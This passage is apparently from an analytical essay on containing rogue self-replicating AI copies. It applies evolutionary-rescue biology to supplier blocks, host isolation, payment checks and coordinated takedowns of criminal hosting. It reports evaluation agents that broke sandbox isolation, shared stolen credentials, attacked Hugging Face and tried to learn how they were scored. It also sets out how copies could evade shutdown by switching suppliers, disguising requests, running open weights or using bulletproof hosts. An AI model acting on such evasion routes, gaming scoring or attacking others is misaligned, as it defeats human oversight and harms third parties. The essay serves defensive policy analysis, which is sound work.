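| Money | Payment companies block cards and accounts | Cryptocurrency, with new tokens replacing blocked ones |
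| Agent software | Defenders exploit a security flaw in it | A repaired version, or different software |

Agents at 100 hosting providers in 50 countries would still share a weakness if they all ran the same unpatched version of OpenClaw. Researchers and hackers have already found many flaws in it, though its developers fix them quickly. Identical model weights would also be a shared weakness, since an input that disables one copy should disable others. Defenders would still have to deliver the input or exploit to each copy. Police reached the machines infected with Emotet through its own update system, but a rogue population might have no such channel.

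Adding different models, software and sources of money would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but adding more hosts would not, as in the example of ten patches.

A fictional scenario illustrates how quickly such variety could disappear. In Ånestrand (2025), an alternative branch of the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, about 100,000 rogue AIs are operating within months of the first escapes. Governments cannot eliminate them all without shutting down most data centres, which would be too expensive. A more capable model then leaks and soon replaces most of the existing rogue AIs.

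The scenario combines two assumptions with opposite effects on survival, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Large numbers make it impractical to remove copies host by host. But replacement by one superior model would leave most copies with the same weaknesses, much as constant mixing spread the same resistance mutations through all of Batra and colleagues' wells. The population becomes uniform sooner when a better type can move more easily between hosts.

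### Agents that depend on a few model suppliers

The dispute about a single decisive action is sharpest for agents that rely on other companies' models. In March 2026, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long periods. If that is right, a handful of companies could stop most such agents by recognising their requests and refusing to answer, no matter how many countries the agents had servers in.

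However, an agent's software can switch suppliers, and the agent can disguise its requests. It could also fall back on an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run, so that no supplier could cut it off by refusing requests. If a population included agents that used many suppliers and others that ran open models, blocking requests would remove only part of it.

The two positions are compatible if they describe different stages. Suppliers have a chokepoint while nearly all capable agents need their models, and they lose it as open models improve or the population diversifies. *Personality Self-Replicators* takes roughly this view. It recommends that suppliers work out in advance how to detect and block such agents, because it may be possible to suppress a small population but much harder to suppress one that has begun to evolve.

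However, rogue AI copies may not diversify. Most edits might make an agent worse at surviving, and new lineages can die out before they spread, as most new mutants do.

Open models succeeded in some of the copying tests by Palisade and by Zhou and Freeman, which makes it harder to argue that only a few companies' models could sustain a rogue population. But copying onto unprotected machines for a few hours is much easier than paying for servers and avoiding detection for months. An agent that runs its own model also needs suitable hardware and has to move gigabytes of weights, so it is harder to copy than a small agent that doesn't carry its model.

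The speed of a shutdown could matter as much as its reach. If a supplier suddenly withdraws access to the model a copy runs on, the copy can no longer reason about how to find another. Ordinary software could still switch it to a second supplier, but only if someone, or the agent itself, had set this up beforehand. Survival would then depend entirely on variants that already exist, as in Fruet and colleagues' model of a sudden antibiotic.

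A gradual or partial block gives the copies more time to adapt. If one supplier starts refusing suspicious requests while others do not, some copies may find requests that get through, and their descendants may be better prepared when the other suppliers follow. Earlier exposure to milder stress helped connected populations of yeast similarly. A simultaneous block would prevent that preparation, but it would require competing companies in several jurisdictions to act together, and it would not affect copies that already ran open models.

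## Whether isolating hosts from one another would stop rogue AI copies

If suppliers cannot coordinate a block, defenders could try to cut the links between the copies' hosts. In Levins's model, a metapopulation eventually dies out if it loses enough of the connections between its patches, even if every patch stays intact. By analogy, rogue copies that could not move between hosts should dwindle too.

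How well the analogy works depends on what defenders cut. AI copies can move, exchange information and draw on shared resources such as models and payment services. Stopping each of these removes a different biological effect:

| What defenders cut | Effect that this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of copies to new hosts | Refilling of hosts that have lost their copies | Copies already on each host, which can still adapt and exchange information |
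| Information passing between copies | Spread of useful variants | Copies on different hosts finding the same solution separately |
| Access to shared models, computing power and payment services | Supply from sources | Copies that run their own model or already have money |

### Stopping copies from moving

A barrier against movement doesn't remove the copies already behind it, so defenders still have to. Suppose copies on household devices would double every three days if left alone, and defenders clear about 16% of the remaining copies each day, the rate that the Mirai clean-up implies. The number of copies would still double about every two weeks. If a barrier also blocked half of all attempts to reach new devices, the number would instead halve about every 11 days. A leaky barrier can therefore work, because it only has to bring the colonization rate below the extinction rate.

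If no copies were removed, the same barrier would only lengthen the doubling time from three days to six, and even a perfect barrier would leave every existing copy running.

The copies on each host could also still adapt on their own. In the earlier example, the two-patch population had a 33% chance of rescue even without migration.

### Information that crosses the barrier

A barrier that stops copies may still let information through, and information can be enough to spread a variant. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

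OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment that limits what it can do. OpenAI says it intends agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, and that it disables internet access for some tasks. But it had given these agents access to a shared store of software packages so they could install tools. Some agents, usually ones that had accidentally received an impossible task, searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of agents in other sandboxes, and one of them set up a message board.

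More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored their work.

Agents shared useful discoveries without having to move into one another's sandboxes. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day it found a way to make a Hugging Face server release unrelated data. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and used it. Agents that arrived later could read what earlier ones had learned, and some agents left scripts that sent information to the board after the agents had stopped running.

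The group also achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some agents tried experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Isolation would have prevented this cooperation as well as the spread of successful methods.

The incident is not an example of evolutionary rescue or of rogue copies surviving in the wild. OpenAI started the agents and supplied their models and computing power. The account describes no agent reproducing, and although the agents learned from one another, better-adapted lines did not leave more descendants. Activity on the board fell sharply after many runs ended, including those of every attack coordinator the investigators identified, though the attack's failure to produce useful results also contributed. Control over computing power therefore still mattered after isolation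 had failed.

The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. The investigation is good evidence that nominal isolation can fail through a shared service, but it does not establish how often that happens.

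Staff can also notice such a channel without closing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue.

Ordinary hosts offer many more ways to communicate than these sandboxes did. A copy on a rented server could leave a note on a public website for copies elsewhere to read. To prevent this, a hosting provider would have to restrict the internet access that its customers pay for, or recognise the notes among all the other data its customers send.

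For some agents, sending information can amount to sending a copy. The text files that define an OpenClaw agent fit in a message, and a recipient with a suitable server could start the agent from them.

Even a complete block on communication would not stop copies of the same model from finding the same workaround independently.

### Cutting off models and money

Cutting off shared resources is more like shutting down the source that sustains a patch than like fencing the patch off. For example, blocking requests to shared GPUs would stop copies of Guan and colleagues' worm that had no GPU of their own, even if they could still exchange files, but copies with their own GPU would continue.

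Payment and identity checks could make new accounts harder to obtain. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in five other countries, recommends such checks against bulletproof hosting providers, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. These providers often rent or resell equipment from legitimate companies. The guidance suggests that internet providers ask new customers for proof of identity, check their bank details, for example with a one-cent payment, and have them send a verification code. Some criminal hosts would fail the last check because they use email addresses and phone numbers that can only receive messages.

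The same checks would obstruct an AI copy that has no bank account or identity documents, but they would do less against one with a stolen identity or a human accomplice. They also depend on the host wanting to know who its customers are. Virtualine, a bulletproof provider that the FBI and European police acted against in October 2026, accepted Bitcoin through addresses that, according to the US Justice Department, let customers pay without worrying that someone would flag their funds as illicit. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) also reports that it advertised openly on hacker forums. A copy with cryptocurrency might find such a host easier to use than an ordinary one.

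### What one leak can restore

A single migrant rarely rebuilds a biological population, because most lone individuals leave no lasting line of descendants, even if they carry a rescue mutation. In a sexually reproducing species, each offspring also inherits only half of the migrant's genes.

A leaked AI copy arrives complete, with every change its line has accumulated. It can sit on a disk as an inactive file until a person or another program starts it. If the number of copies then doubles every three days and nobody removes any, there will be about 1,000 after a month.

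The more hosts defenders isolate, therefore, the more barriers can fail. If they isolate 1,000 hosts and each barrier has a 99.9% chance of holding for a month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the barriers fail independently. A shared flaw, like the package store in OpenAI's system, could open many barriers at once.

A leak in the isolation does not always let the copies persist. In the example with household devices, the copies declined even though half of their attempts to spread succeeded, because defenders removed them faster than they spread. The danger is greatest when defenders clear the known hosts and then stop looking, since one surviving file can restore the whole line.

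### Other people use the hosts

Strict isolation would harm people unconnected to the rogue copies, because the same machines and networks carry their websites, email and business records. Efforts to block criminal hosting already face this problem. The internet is made up of separately run networks, each with an identifying number that other networks can use to filter its traffic. CISA warns that blocking an entire network by its number can also block legitimate users, particularly when criminals spread their equipment thinly across many networks.

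The block may not last long, either, because a bulletproof provider can obtain a new network number in two to five business days and move its old internet addresses to it. CISA therefore recommends more selective filters, regular reviews and a way for customers to challenge mistakes. It also suggests an industry code under which providers would block a network's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days, and then ask its operator to confirm that it had removed the offending customers. If it had not, they would repeat the block, which would give the operator a reason to remove customers that blocking alone would leave in place.

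Blocking fewer connections between hosts does less harm to legitimate users but leaves rogue copies more ways to reach one another, so the barrier that contains them best is unlikely to be the best one for users. For example, if a provider blocked messages between two suspicious accounts, the accounts could still communicate through a public website they both use.

### Could isolation preserve dangerous variants?

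Isolation might also backfire. In the model by Fruet and colleagues, small, isolated patches preserved resistant bacteria. Separate hosts might likewise preserve variants of an AI copy that would have disappeared in a mixed population, including one that a future scanner would miss.

For the biological result to apply to rogue AI copies, a variant needs time to take over its patch before the threat arrives. *Spatial structure facilitates evolutionary rescue by drug resistance* gives the average time this takes as (N − 1)/g for a variant that is neither beneficial nor harmful and does eventually take over. Here N is the number of individuals in the patch, and g is the rate at which each dies and another replaces it. If copies last three days on average, a takeover would require about 27 days among ten copies and more than eight years among 1,000 copies at one provider.

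A machine with room for only one copy is an extreme case, because any variant there is already the whole local population. A new account founded by a single altered copy is similar. These small patches would fit the model better than a provider with thousands of interacting copies.

The variant must also carry little or no disadvantage, and unaltered copies must rarely replace it. A renamed file might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if copies constantly restore a standard version of their code, or if they can exchange improvements while their hosts are nominally isolated.

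Useful variants must be rare as well, or some would probably exist without isolation. Suppose one copy in a hundred changes its own code, and one in a hundred of those changes would evade a scanner that defenders introduce later. A population of 10,000 copies would then contain one suitable variant on average, which is already too many for isolation to have its full effect. If both fractions were ten times smaller, the average would be 0.01, and variants taking over separate patches by chance could matter more. Nobody has measured these rates in a population of rogue copies.

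Copies could also save old versions of themselves as files, which the bacteria in the model cannot do. A mixed population with good archives would not need isolated hosts to preserve variety. But if the copies had no archives, they might all adopt one successful version when mixed, and isolating hosts could then leave defenders facing several versions instead of one.

The objection is most plausible if defenders isolate small groups of copies and leave them running for a long time before introducing a scanner. Removing copies quickly would give variants less time to become established. If the barriers stayed in place, they would also make it harder for a variant that survived on one host to repopulate the others.

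### Closing the hosts together

Isolating hosts from one another leaves the copies on healthy hosts in place. Shutting down all hosts at once removes those copies, so they can't spread back to hosts that were already closed. Movement between hosts then no longer helps the copies survive, just as dispersal has no effect on evolutionary rescue when all patches of habitat deteriorate at once.

Suppose rogue copies run on 100 hosts, many other hosts are available, and the number of occupied hosts can double every three days. If defenders close ten, copies on the other 90 will replace them in about 11 hours. If defenders close 94 at once, copies on the remaining six will need about 12 days to return to 100 hosts. Closing ten a week would close just as many in about ten weeks, but at that growth rate it would never eliminate the population. Isolating hosts could lengthen the 12-day recovery. If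 it halved the rate of spread, defenders would have about 24 days to find the last six hosts.

European authorities now coordinate many closures over a few days. A joint action on 19 and 20 May dismantled 33 servers of a criminal VPN, a service that hides its users' locations (Eurojust, 2026). In a five-day action in June, authorities from eight countries took down malware that criminals could rent (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). In March, eight countries acted against a proxy service that allegedly operated in 102 countries (Eurojust, *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down*, 2026). As with Emotet, a small group of authorities could reach the infrastructure behind a much wider network.

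Police also acted simultaneously against Virtualine, with the FBI and German police targeting the suspects and infrastructure while Dutch police seized servers, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster*. Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that the Dutch took dozens of physical servers, which disabled hundreds of virtual ones, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers. Such data could help defenders find copies on other hosts.

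Surprise mattered because, from March 2026, Virtualine sold a protection plan under which it would respond to an official police request by transferring the customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine". A request would thus have led Virtualine to move the server to another host before police could act.

Within hours, Virtualine posted a letter on a second domain claiming that it could rebrand in a day or less. Silent Push, a security company, found that parts of an associated network were still reachable, though much less visible to the rest of the internet. It also counted 50 bulletproof providers that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months. This suggests that these companies are under real pressure, but they can get new numbers quickly, so the count doesn't measure how many stopped operating.

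Sanctions have been slower and easier to anticipate. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned PQHosting and the two brothers behind it. They supplied one of the main internet connections of Stark Industries, a hosting network that the EU linked to Russian cyberattacks. News of the sanctions leaked nearly two weeks early, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the network's assets moved to a new company in that time. The sanctions also missed Stark's other connection, through the Dutch company MIRhosting. A year passed before Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers.

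MIRhosting's founder, one of the two, denies that the transfer was meant to evade sanctions. He argues that closing a legitimate company "will harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but customers did lose data. A notice told them the contents of the seized servers could not be recovered.

Aeza, another bulletproof provider, also had time to move. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced the first US sanctions on Aeza on 1 July 2025. On 20 July, Silent Push detected some of Aeza's internet addresses moving to a network operated by Hypercore, a British company. The US and UK sanctioned Hypercore in November, and Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a front that Aeza had used to keep operating. The four months between the two sanctions would allow about 40 doublings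 at the rate in the example, far more than any real supply of hosts could support.

Preparing to act against a host often takes longer still. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* describes almost a decade of activity before Britain, the US and Australia sanctioned the Russian provider Media Land in November 2025. Truță (2026), in *US indicts three Russians accused of powering global cybercrime*, reports criminal charges that followed a seven-year investigation. Authorities may close servers in a day, but they must first identify them and obtain the legal powers to act. Rogue copies that changed hosts every few days could make much of what investigators had learned obsolete.

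Repeated shutdowns may work where a single one does not. In *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments*, frequent population crashes could eliminate resistant bacteria from nearly the whole grid. With rogue copies, each shutdown would similarly have to come before the survivors of the last one had replaced their losses.
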